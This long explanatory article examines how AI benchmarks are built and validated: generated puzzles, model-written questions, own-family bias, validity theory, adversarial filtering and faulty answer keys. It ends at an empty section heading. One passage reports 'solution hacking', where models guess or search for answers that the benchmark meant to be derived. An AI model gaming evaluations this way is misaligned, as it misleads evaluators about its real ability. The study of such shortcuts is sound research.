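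The scores in the table come from different dates. The chess score is from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (July 2026). SpatialViz-Bench has no up-to-date leaderboard, and Epoch AI copies the benchmark's scores from its paper. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) adds a newer result for a single task.

| Benchmark | Questions | Where the answers come from | Best score |
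|---|---|---|---|
| SnorkelSpatial | 330 | The program carries out the moves | 99% (GPT-5.4) |
| SpatialViz-Bench | 1,180 | Code and design software for 11 tasks, experts for one | 44.66% (Gemini 2.5 Pro); 50.0% on 3D rotation alone (GPT-5.2) |
| BeyondBench | 1,000 per task variation, or 100 per task for commercial models | Direct calculation or a solver | 83.57% (GPT-5) |
| Chess Puzzles | 100 | A chess engine | 64.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

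GPT-5.4 scored 99% on SnorkelSpatial, and Snorkel AI has archived the benchmark, although in theory a generated benchmark need never saturate because its makers can make the questions harder. The test also barely separated the models at the bottom of the leaderboard, where 19 of the 33 scored between 11.8% and 15.5%. SnorkelSpatial sets difficulty by the number of actions in a question, from 10 to 200, but this is only a rough guide to how hard the question is. An abridged sample has four actions and asks which way one particle faces at the end. Two of the actions turn the other particle and one moves the first particle without turning it, so only the last, a half-turn of the whole board, affects the answer.

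In BeyondBench, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with problem size. Models solved 80% to 90% of 4 by 4 Sudoku grids but under 10% of 9 by 9 grids. Most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more. In puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum, longer words often made the task easier, and the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4%. This contradicts Srivastava and colleagues' own claim that difficulty always increases with problem size. Makers of generators therefore have to measure difficulty by testing models or people, because the settings alone don't reveal it.

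If a problem's expected answer would take up too much of the model's output limit, the benchmark's generator repeatedly shrinks the problem by a fifth until the answer fits. This avoids failing a model for running out of space, but models with different limits may be tested on problems of different sizes.

BeyondBench is more careful than most about answers. For puzzles such as Sudoku, a solver finds every valid solution, the generator skips problems that have none, and the marking accepts any valid solution. The paper also says that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, which makes an exact match with training data very unlikely. As in the cube example, that number is partly inflated by counting the same puzzle more than once. The Sudoku count includes grids with the digits swapped round, and the Tower of Hanoi count includes different letters for the pegs. Srivastava and colleagues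 used the same starting number for the random draws in every experiment, so anyone with the code and settings could regenerate their test.

Questions whose answers a program can compute pose another difficulty, because many models can now write and run programs themselves. GPT-5's overall accuracy on BeyondBench fell by 16.81% without access to tools. On the cube question, a model with access to code could write the generator's formula in a few lines and answer correctly every time. A score from a generated benchmark means little unless its makers report whether the model could run code.

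No short formula gives the best move in a chess position. Epoch AI's generator plays the first six moves of a game at random, then lets the chess engine Stockfish play on at a randomly chosen strength. It then uses Stockfish at full strength to find positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions where the best move simply wins an undefended piece or captures a more valuable one, since these are usually too obvious. It produced about one usable position for every five games.

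The answer key depends on the judgement of the chess engine Stockfish. An October 2026 audit by Generality Labs prompted Epoch AI to check its records, which were too poor to establish which version of Stockfish it had used. The auditors approved the benchmark overall but found that the language model used to extract moves from replies had made a few errors. The new version drops that model. The tested model now submits its move as four characters, such as b1c3, and code compares them with the key.

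Five chess players also tried 20 puzzles each. The two best both got 75%, although one was rated 2400 and the other 2035, while a player rated 2265 got only 50%. Twenty puzzles are too few to rank the players, but the results suggest that the puzzles are hard for strong amateurs who spend a few minutes on each. Models averaged 5.4 points lower on the sampled puzzles than on the full set, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.0% on all 100, is probably more than 11 points behind the best two players.

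In 2025, the gap between people and models was much larger on SpatialViz-Bench, where people averaged 82.46%. On 3D rotation, people scored about 79% and GPT-5.2 scored 50.0%. The gap has probably narrowed, because image understanding has improved since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. Scores also vary widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% at following arrows as they move across a grid, compared with 90% for people, but 32.5% on 3D rotation.

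Wang and colleagues designed their wrong answer options deliberately. In the 3D rotation task, their program creates these options by mirroring the view or removing a cube, and it records why each one is wrong. Researchers can then check whether a model tends to confuse an object with its mirror image.

Experts wrote every question for one of the twelve tasks from scratch, after looking at public simulations, because code that kept the physics consistent was too difficult to write. The task shows a mechanical system, such as a set of gears, and asks how motion passes through it. People scored 87.5% on these questions. The best model, the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 63.75%, although it averaged only 33.31% on the whole benchmark.

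## Questions written by a language model

A language model that writes a cube question usually just states an answer, whereas a generator computes it. A model asked for a puzzle about a block with two missing cubes may word it clearly but give 60 as the answer, because it added the gain in surface area from each missing cube separately. Solvers who give the correct answer, 58, are then marked wrong. A second model that checks the answer will miss the error if it makes the same mistake.

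A language model can write more kinds of questions than a template can. The cube template produces only cube questions, but a model can write thousands of questions about what a negated sentence in an encyclopedia article implies, which no formula can answer.

The usual pipeline is meant to make up for the missing computation. Someone writes instructions describing the questions, and a model produces more than the test needs. Further model calls discard the questions that break the rules, and people check some or all of the rest. Only the human check is independent of a language model's judgement, but it is slow and expensive.

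### Two reading tests, written twice

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used this pipeline to recreate two reading-comprehension tests that paid crowd workers had written. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage. DROP questions require the reader to count, subtract or compare quantities in a passage.

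Both tests also have edited versions that change the answer. One CondaQA passage says that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car. In the edited passage the guitar burns too, and the question is whether he could use it after the fire. A stricter score, called consistency, gives credit only when a model answers every version correctly.

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions. The researchers first prompted it with the instructions for the crowd workers, but only 6 of 16 CondaQA questions and 4 of 16 DROP questions met the original guidelines, so they wrote new prompts. For CondaQA, they had the model identify what the sentence negates, reverse the negation and consider what the negation implies before writing a question.

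Generating extra questions raised those rates. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and the pipeline kept the first one that passed every filter. Each filter was a separate model call. One DROP filter checked that the question needed more than one part of the passage, and another checked that it needed no outside knowledge. Adding examples of nine kinds of reasoning helped with DROP, but a similar addition made the CondaQA questions much worse.

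With the final prompts, 72.8% of a sample of 114 CondaQA questions were valid after all the automatic filtering. For DROP, 88.7% of a sample of 100 were valid. The DROP prompt had scored 100% on its pilot sample of 16, so a small pilot can be misleading.

Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared model-written and hand-written items, shown in random order, and chose the one that better fit the specification. They often preferred the model's items, though by small margins. For CondaQA questions, they preferred the model's item in 11 comparisons and the hand-written one in 10, with 10 ties. For DROP questions, they preferred the model's item in 8 and the hand-written one in 6, with 18 ties. The model did better on paraphrases of negated passages and worse on edits that add a reasoning step to a DROP question.

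The margins grow when the model-written items are limited to those that both an annotator and one of the researchers judged valid, but this removes the model's bad items and keeps the crowd workers' bad ones. The safer conclusion is that experts who looked at the questions saw no general advantage for the hand-written ones. Gill and colleagues think the model's items did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

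### Valid but easier

The researchers next gave both versions to five models. They kept only model-written questions that one of the researchers had judged valid and on which at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer. Each pair in the table lists the score on the hand-written version, then the score on the model-written version. DROP's main score measures how many words a reply shares with the answer key.

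| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA consistency | DROP word overlap | DROP consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 | 28.0 / 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 | 60.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 | 28.0 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 | 22.0 / 44.0 |

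All five models did better on the model-written questions in plain accuracy and word overlap. Llama, which Gill and colleagues name as the one exception to the general pattern, did worse only on CondaQA consistency, where its score fell by about 15 points. This drop amounts to roughly six question bundles out of 44, so chance could account for much of it.

The model rankings on CondaQA changed completely between the human-written and model-written versions. GPT-4o went from last to first in accuracy, and Llama went from first to last in consistency. Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. But on DROP, the five models ranked in the same order by word overlap in both versions, so the conclusion rests on a few dozen CondaQA questions.

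The DROP gap is also hard to interpret because the hand-written sample was unusually difficult. It included only questions for which someone had also written a harder version. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on this sample, 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test, and 84.8 on the model-written set. The model's questions were therefore much easier than the sample but about as hard as ordinary DROP questions. The CondaQA comparison is more reliable because o3-mini scored 72.4 on both the hand-written sample and the full development set. It scored 83.1 on the model-written questions.

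The model's CondaQA questions were shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the crowd workers' questions. The filters may also have reduced difficulty, since a model can more easily recognise a plain question as valid. Gill and colleagues similarly suggest that breaking the task into small verified steps may have improved validity and reduced difficulty.

All five models are now old. The strongest, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would write or solve. The warning about method is less dated. Even when experts check that a question is valid, their check does not show whether it is too easy.

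### Broken questions and weak ones

*BenchBench* compared question-writing models, which it calls designers, on a much larger scale. Its six main designers worked from summaries of four existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The summaries listed topics, typical terms and short examples. Two more designers wrote questions for one test only, and together the eight produced 16,669 questions.

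Automatic checks then removed questions in the wrong format, and a judge model checked each question, along with its answer key and some sample replies, for ambiguity, wrong keys and badly posed problems. About 89% of the questions, 14,893, remained. The table gives the share of each main designer's questions that were removed, along with two measurements from a panel of answering models. Discrimination is how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

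| Designer | Broken questions | Mean discrimination | Mean share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 84.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 80.8% |

Designers that wrote more broken questions also tended to write questions with weaker discrimination, with a correlation of −0.62. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer key marks down the models that solve the problem, which makes strong and weak models harder to tell apart. But the correlation comes from only six designers and depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which was best on both measures. Without it, the correlation is about −0.15.

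The automatic checks may also have discarded some sound questions. They removed 11% of questions, but when two people reviewed a sample of 150, at least one of them found a fatal flaw in only 5 of the 146 that both had labelled, or 3.4%. The reviewers agreed poorly on finer ratings such as ambiguity.

The last column of the table matters more for anyone who wants a hard test. The panel consisted mainly of small, fast models, which were told to answer without showing any steps. They still got more than 80% right on every designer's surviving questions, although the designers had been told to include some tricky ones. That leaves little room for stronger models to score higher.

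How well a model answered questions was also a poor guide to how well it wrote them. Across models that did both, the rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The best question writer varied by subject. Qwen3-Next had the weakest discrimination overall but the strongest on the Chinese computer science questions.

### Taking the answers from documents

A model can write more reliable questions if it works from a source. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), the writing model gets a section of a document, lists its topics, and writes one question per topic with an answer and a justification. The models that take the test never see the document. Like the code in a question generator, the source helps make the answers correct, because the writing model restates a fact instead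 of producing one from memory.

Majurski and Matuszek applied the method to passages from twelve existing question-answering datasets to compare the new questions with hand-written ones on the same material. They ranked 13 models on each version. For nine of the thirteen models that wrote questions, the rank correlation between the hand-written and generated multiple-choice versions was between 0.74 and 0.92. For the other four, all fairly small, it was between 0.25 and 0.60. For a mixture of questions from five writing models, it was 0.91.

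These figures look much better than the reshuffled CondaQA rankings, but the models in this study were easier to rank. Majurski and Matuszek compared models ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1, and even a crude test can put such a wide range in roughly the right order. The five models in the CondaQA comparison were much closer in ability.

The correlation for the five-writer mixture also fell from 0.91 on multiple-choice questions to 0.61 on questions without answer options. Llama 4 Maverick, the writer with the highest multiple-choice correlation, had also reworded the hand-written questions so that they made sense without the passage. This could have made the hand-written and generated questions more alike, although Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewording made little difference.

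Grounded questions could still be too easy. Every model scored near 100% on a set written by GPT-4.1 mini. Questions with a lot of added detail tended to be easier, probably because the detail hinted at the answer. The CondaQA questions were easy too, but unusually short, so length is not a reliable sign of difficulty.

In a separate trial, an open model from OpenAI wrote questions from six free textbooks to imitate MMLU-Pro, a well-known test that covers many subjects. The researchers checked 120 of the questions by hand and found 111 fully correct. One of the faulty questions asked for an equation with a certain property. Infinitely many equations would be correct, but the answer key listed only one. Majurski and Matuszek say the method is not yet suitable for measuring the most capable models.

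Bommarito (2026) reached a similar result in *SHELF*, which used 62,899 model-written documents to test software that sorts and searches library material. The systems' ranking carried over fairly well to human-written text, but their scores did not.

### Favouring one's own family

If models score higher on questions written by a model from the same company, the choice of writer can determine which model scores highest. The CondaQA results suggest this may happen. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, and GPT-4o and o3-mini, also from OpenAI, gained the most accuracy. On DROP, however, Llama gained more than any OpenAI model.

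*BenchBench* measured the effect by subtracting a family's accuracy on other families' questions from its accuracy on its own. On the English computer science questions, which had the most families, the eight gaps ranged from −9.1 points for Claude to +2.6 for GPT, and six were positive. These gaps are hard to interpret because a family that writes harder questions than its rivals will appear to be biased against itself.

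Comparing model families on the same questions helps separate the effect of who wrote a question from how hard it is. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) made this comparison with 3,266 questions about wine, most of them written by five models from facts that a program had collected from registries, journals and reference sites. Google's models scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions from their own family, but other families also scored lower on them, so those questions were harder. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on their own family's questions, while no other family scored higher on them. OpenAI's models showed no clear gap.

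Claude did worse on its own family's questions in one study and better in the other, which suggests that the effect depends on the subject and the pipeline as well as the company. It can also be large for one model when the average is near zero. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) found an average own-family advantage of 0.5 points on tasks for AI agents, but GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Removing each model's own-family tasks moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and left the ranking almost unchanged. This correction was possible because several families wrote the tasks and none supplied more than 18% of them, so it would not work for a test with only one writer.

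### Have newer models closed the difficulty gap?

Newer models can produce hard tests. In *DynamicMCPBench*, one model explores live online services and completes a goal, and another turns the record of that run into a task. The best of 24 agents solved 51% of the 750 tasks, and 31% of the tasks were solved by none of them. The difficulty comes from the amount of work rather than clever wording. Agents solved 39% of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 13% of those that needed five or more.

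Some of the difficulty was spurious. For 104 of the 750 tasks, the recorded run did not fully meet the task's requirements. These tasks were more than four times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every agent, and removing them raised every score by about six points.

The wine questions had the same problem. Sixteen model configurations all missed the same 97 questions, and a review found that 54 of these were defective, with faults such as wrong answer keys or duplicate options. *RankJudge* (2026), a model-written test of AI judges, dropped the items it ranked hardest because they were also the noisiest. Hand-written tests have flaws too, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found them in all six leading benchmarks it audited. But anyone who uses a model to write questions and keeps only those that other models fail should expect a large share of them to be defective.

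*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of newer models as question writers. It gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, 16 hours each to build a short test that would rank other models in the same order as an expensive coding benchmark. It used two such benchmarks, so the models built ten tests. Each writer could see the scores and work of seven models and revise its questions and marking accordingly. Three more models stayed hidden until the end.

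The ten tests put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the right order, where random ordering would get about 50%. On six of them, the differences between models were less than half their original size. GPT-5.4's imitation of one benchmark kept only about 6% of the spread. Seven of the ten also gave higher average scores than the original, as in the CondaQA result, though here the writers could change the marking as well as the questions. Zhu and colleagues call the tests "far from being reliable substitutes" for the costly ones. The task was demanding, because a prompt that a model can answer in minutes may not measure what hours of work on a codebase would.

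This evidence suggests that the gap has not closed. A likely reason is that models judge difficulty poorly, so they have little basis for following an instruction to write a hard question. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' estimates with real difficulty data from a large reading and writing test. All of the language models had trouble identifying hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Khudov's wine questions show the same weakness. A panel of three models judged that about 83% of a sample could be answered without the source, while a human reviewer could answer only about 12%.

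Measuring a question's difficulty avoids the need to trust the writer's estimate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) sorts a benchmark's existing questions by difficulty and finds the largest gap between neighbours. A model then rewrites nearby questions to produce one of a difficulty that falls in that gap. A statistical model fitted to the original benchmark estimates how hard each rewrite is, and the estimates guide the next attempt. Experts review the final question before it joins the set. For the cube question, someone could ask for twenty rewrites, run several models on each, keep the ones that only some models solve, and count the exposed faces by hand.

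## Validity: whether the questions test the ability they name

Counting the exposed faces by hand confirms the answer to a cube question, but it doesn't show how a model reached that answer. The model may have reasoned about a solid object, tracked coordinates or remembered a similar exercise. Determining which of these a score reflects is a problem of validity, which psychologists who write tests for people worked on long before language models existed.

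The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score and not to the test itself. A score depends on the questions, who answers them and the conditions, so the same test can support one interpretation but not another. If a model gets 90% of a set of cube questions right, that is good evidence that it can work out surface areas from a written description, but weaker evidence that it can picture solid objects. If the model could run code, the first conclusion should be qualified to mention that help.

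Messick described two threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the ability. A set made up entirely of removed-cube questions, for example, doesn't test rotation, folding or map reading. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ability. Difficult prose in a science test lowers the scores of poor readers who know the science. A clue in the format, or a reading passage that some people already know, raises scores without any extra ability. Messick thought both threats affect every test to some degree.

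Which skills count as irrelevant depends on how the makers define the ability. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" in one set of American teaching standards. In the cube question, counting with coordinates is a legitimate method if spatial reasoning means getting correct answers about objects in space, but it avoids the task if spatial reasoning means forming something like a mental picture.

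### One author's habits

A person who writes thirty questions tends to reuse the same few devices, so a hand-written set can easily be too narrow. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score there would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

A set can also be too easy if every question has a catch, because a model can do well by assuming there is one. On the cube questions, such a model might always subtract two squares for contact between the removed cubes. It would correctly answer 58 when the cubes touch. The author can detect this habit by adding control questions without a catch. For example, if the two cubes come from the middles of the top and bottom faces, the answer is 62, but the model would answer 60.

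Short answers bring another problem, because a solver can sometimes find them without the reasoning the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking. The model guesses, searches numerically or tries candidates until one fits. Their paper, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, reports it in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of those to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark written by experts.

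Discounting hacked solutions can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 48.1% and Kimi K3 46.9% on final answers, but Kimi K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0% on answers that were both correct and free of hacking. The model judges behind these figures agreed with human experts on 75% of a held-out sample and caught only about 61% of the solutions that experts had labelled as hacks, so Kimi K3's 3.7-point lead could disappear with better judges.

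One of the paper's examples also illustrates Messick's point about definitions. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the model skipped the expected derivation. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer is correct. The solution is a failure only if the question was meant to test a particular method.

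Telling models to avoid shortcuts, and to abstain if they had no valid derivation, lowered accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. A little over half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers reached by shortcuts, and the rest came from losing sound solutions.

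### Patterns in generated questions

A program that generates questions can repeat its author's oversight in every one. Suppose a program writes surface-area questions by removing only corner cubes from a 3 by 3 by 3 block. A corner cube has three exposed squares and touches three other cubes, so removing it loses three squares and exposes three new ones. No two corner cubes touch, so the surface area stays at 54 whichever ones the program removes. The program can write 255 questions, one for each possible selection of corners, and every answer key will be correct, but a model can score 100% by always answering 54.

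Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found milder versions of this in two template-based tests of spatial reasoning from images and video. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one.

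To measure how much such patterns help, they trained a small text-only model, which never saw a picture or a video, on four fifths of a test's questions and answers and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until it had answered every question. Its score rose from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench.

The usual check is a blind test, which hides the picture and measures how well a model does without it. This reveals only the shortcuts that the model already uses. Blind scores were close to 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need the image. Training on the test's text then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

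*CausalSpatial* (2026) reports how models performed when parts of the input were removed from a benchmark about how objects would move and collide. Accuracy fell from roughly 45–52% to 9–35% without the image or without the question text. Given only the answer options or only a generic template, models mostly chose "Not Sure". The paper concludes that the options and templates carry little usable information. The result suggests that models not trained on the benchmark don't exploit these cues, but the options and templates may still contain patterns that a model could learn through training.

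Blind tests are also limited by the model used to run them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal multiple-choice test built by discarding questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6 then answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly under the same condition. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% by choosing option A 92% of the time, because A was correct for 29% of the questions.

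Removing predictable questions reduces shortcuts but can make the mixture of questions less balanced. Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each question type in VSI-Bench and deleted 2,768 of its 5,130 questions. For a video model trained on questions from the same templates, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. Deleting the same number at random left the gap between the two scores unchanged on average. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate test.

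Questions written by a language model can also miss part of the ability they name or let something else affect the scores. The easier, model-written CondaQA questions probably left out some of the harder reasoning. If models from the same family as the question writer have an advantage, their scores rise for a reason unrelated to the ability. A variant usually keeps the faults of its seed question, since changing the numbers in a narrow question does not broaden it.

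### Keeping the questions that models fail

Benchmark makers often select questions because current models get them wrong. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics.

Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model succeeded, because a model may guess correctly. Contributors tested questions with images on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this stage and went to human reviewers.

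The process for collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam gave contributors a reason to look for anything that made the models fail. One contributor, cesaregardito, writes in the blog post *Humanity's last exam* that question writers could check how the models did on their questions. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

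A question with a wrong key easily passes such a filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, of which 700 are easy, 250 are hard and 50 have wrong keys. Suppose also that each model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly, a 20% chance on a hard one and no chance of matching a wrong key, and that the models' errors are independent within each group. The table shows what is left after filtering with one model and with six.

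| Questions kept | Easy | Hard | Wrong key | Share with wrong key | Score of an equally able new model | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 700 | 250 | 50 | 5% | 68% | 95% |
| Those that one model failed | 70 | 200 | 50 | 16% | 32% | 84% |
| Those that six models failed | 0 | 66 | 50 | 43% | 11% | 57% |

In the same example, the filter model is itself at a disadvantage. Suppose the single filter model retakes its 320 surviving questions and now gets a tenth of the 270 sound ones right. It scores 8%, while the equally able new model scores 32%, although both would score 68% on all the candidate questions.

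Real filters should do less damage than the one in the example. Models tend to fail the same hard questions, so more of the sound questions pass a filter that requires six failures, and human reviewers remove some of the bad ones. The Humanity's Last Exam organisers also ran audits and corrected errors after release.

Models used to filter a benchmark's questions were at only a small disadvantage in the one case where researchers have measured the effect closely. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines MMLU-Pro, whose makers used models to filter questions from an older test, MMLU. On the questions that were kept, the five filter models scored 1.68 points lower than models of similar overall accuracy that were not used for filtering. The ranking changed mostly among weak models that were close to guessing. Among the 35 stronger models, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped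 places, no more than random selection could produce.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtered tests can be unfairly hard for a model built on the same pretrained model as the filter model, and that rankings changed with the choice of filter model. The paper tested much older models, but companies still release families of related models, so the concern remains plausible.

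The published scores on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with a disadvantage for the models used to screen its questions, but they don't prove there was one. The four models that screened every question, with or without images, scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't used for screening, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, but it was a newer reasoning model.

The organisers defend the filter by arguing that the test would otherwise be too easy. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, calls the low scores "partially by design" and adds that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) also supports dropping easy questions, because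 they often include leaked or gameable ones.

This is a good defence of using the exam to track later models. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3% in the *Nature* article, so the exam could register improvement that MMLU no longer could. But it gives little support to the article's other conclusion, that the low scores reveal a marked gap between models and human experts, because the filter would have produced low scores for the models of the time however close they were to experts. Measuring the gap requires experts' scores on the same questions, or model scores on a random sample of the questions before filtering.

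Benchmark makers who want hard questions can reduce the bias by filtering with models they leave out of the final comparison. They can also have someone solve each remaining question without seeing the answer key, which is slow but can catch faulty questions that the filter lets through.

### What benchmark makers report

Few benchmark makers provide evidence that their questions test the ability they name. Bean and colleagues ran a keyword search on 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then recorded any support each article gave for linking its score to the ability it named.

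| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

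The definitions of the abilities being tested were often weak, and nearly half concerned abilities with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and almost every article had at least one weakness.

These percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

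Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, admit the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors and justify the link between the score and the ability. For GSM8K, they suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem needs. They also suggest letting a model answer with an expression that the marking program evaluates, so that arithmetic slips don't count as failures of reasoning. On the cube question, a model could then submit 6 × 25 − 2 × 46 instead of 58.

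### Evidence that would support a score

Human baselines help separate weak models from badly worded questions. If people succeed and models fail, the questions at least test something ordinary people can do. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because a model trained on thousands of questions from the same templates may have learned patterns in the answers that a person taking the test once could not.

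Messick calls agreement with other tests convergent evidence. Models that do well on cube questions should also do well on other spatial tasks, such as recognising a rotated object. He also asks for discriminant evidence, which rules out other explanations. Cube scores should correlate more strongly with spatial scores than with arithmetic scores. This is hard to show with language models because newer models usually improve on most tasks at once. A more informative comparison would take models with similar arithmetic scores and check whether their cube scores still predict how well they recognise rotated objects.

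Messick thought that changing a test's conditions was probably more informative than studying correlations, and that examining how people reach their answers might be the most informative. For the cube question, a researcher could describe the missing cubes by coordinates in one version and show them in a drawing in another. A model that succeeds only with coordinates is probably good at keeping track of the listed cubes.

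Irrelevant changes to a question should not affect the score. In the compass-direction study, however, accuracy depended on whether the traveller was hiking or driving. Removing information needed for the answer should lower the score, but sometimes it doesn't. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cites a method that improved a model's spatial answers and could keep its gain when a grey blank replaced the image. The model's answer should also change when the correct answer does, for example when the second missing cube is moved from beside the first to beneath it.

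## Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

These checks all rely on the answer key, which can be wrong even when the answer is a single whole number. Suppose someone removes the middle cube of each face from the 3 by 3 by 3 block. The 21 remaining cubes have 24 touching pairs, so the generator's formula gives 6 × 21 − 2 × 24 = 78. Counting by hand also gives 78, because each removal adds four squares to the original 54 and no two removed cubes touch.

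But the cube at the centre of the block touched only the six removed cubes, so it is now loose. A reader who takes "the solid that remains" to mean one connected object will leave it out and answer 72. If the block stands on a table, the loose cube drops into the hole in the bottom face, where it touches four neighbours, and the total area becomes 70. A program that only applies the formula records 78 and marks the other two answers wrong.

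A short program can check for loose cubes. It marks any one of the remaining cubes, then the cubes touching that one, then the cubes touching those, and continues until it finds no more. Any cube left unmarked is loose.

Without the check, faulty questions would be fairly common. If the program removes six cubes at random, at least one corner cube is loose in 13,912 of the 296,010 possible cases, or about one in 21.

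### Separate mistakes and shared mistakes

Mistakes in hand-written questions are mostly independent. If each question has a 5% chance of a wrong key, a set of thirty has a 79% chance of containing at least one. Finding one wrong key does little to help find the others, so someone has to solve every question again.

Correcting a faulty template, such as the road template in the compass-direction test, fixes every question made from it. Reading a few samples will expose a fault that appears in every question, but may miss one that appears only with particular values. For example, someone who reads 20 random six-cube questions has a 38% chance of seeing no loose corner.

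Model-written questions, such as the broken ones in BenchBench, can have unrelated errors in individual answers as well as one misunderstanding that the model repeats across many questions.

### The river-crossing dispute

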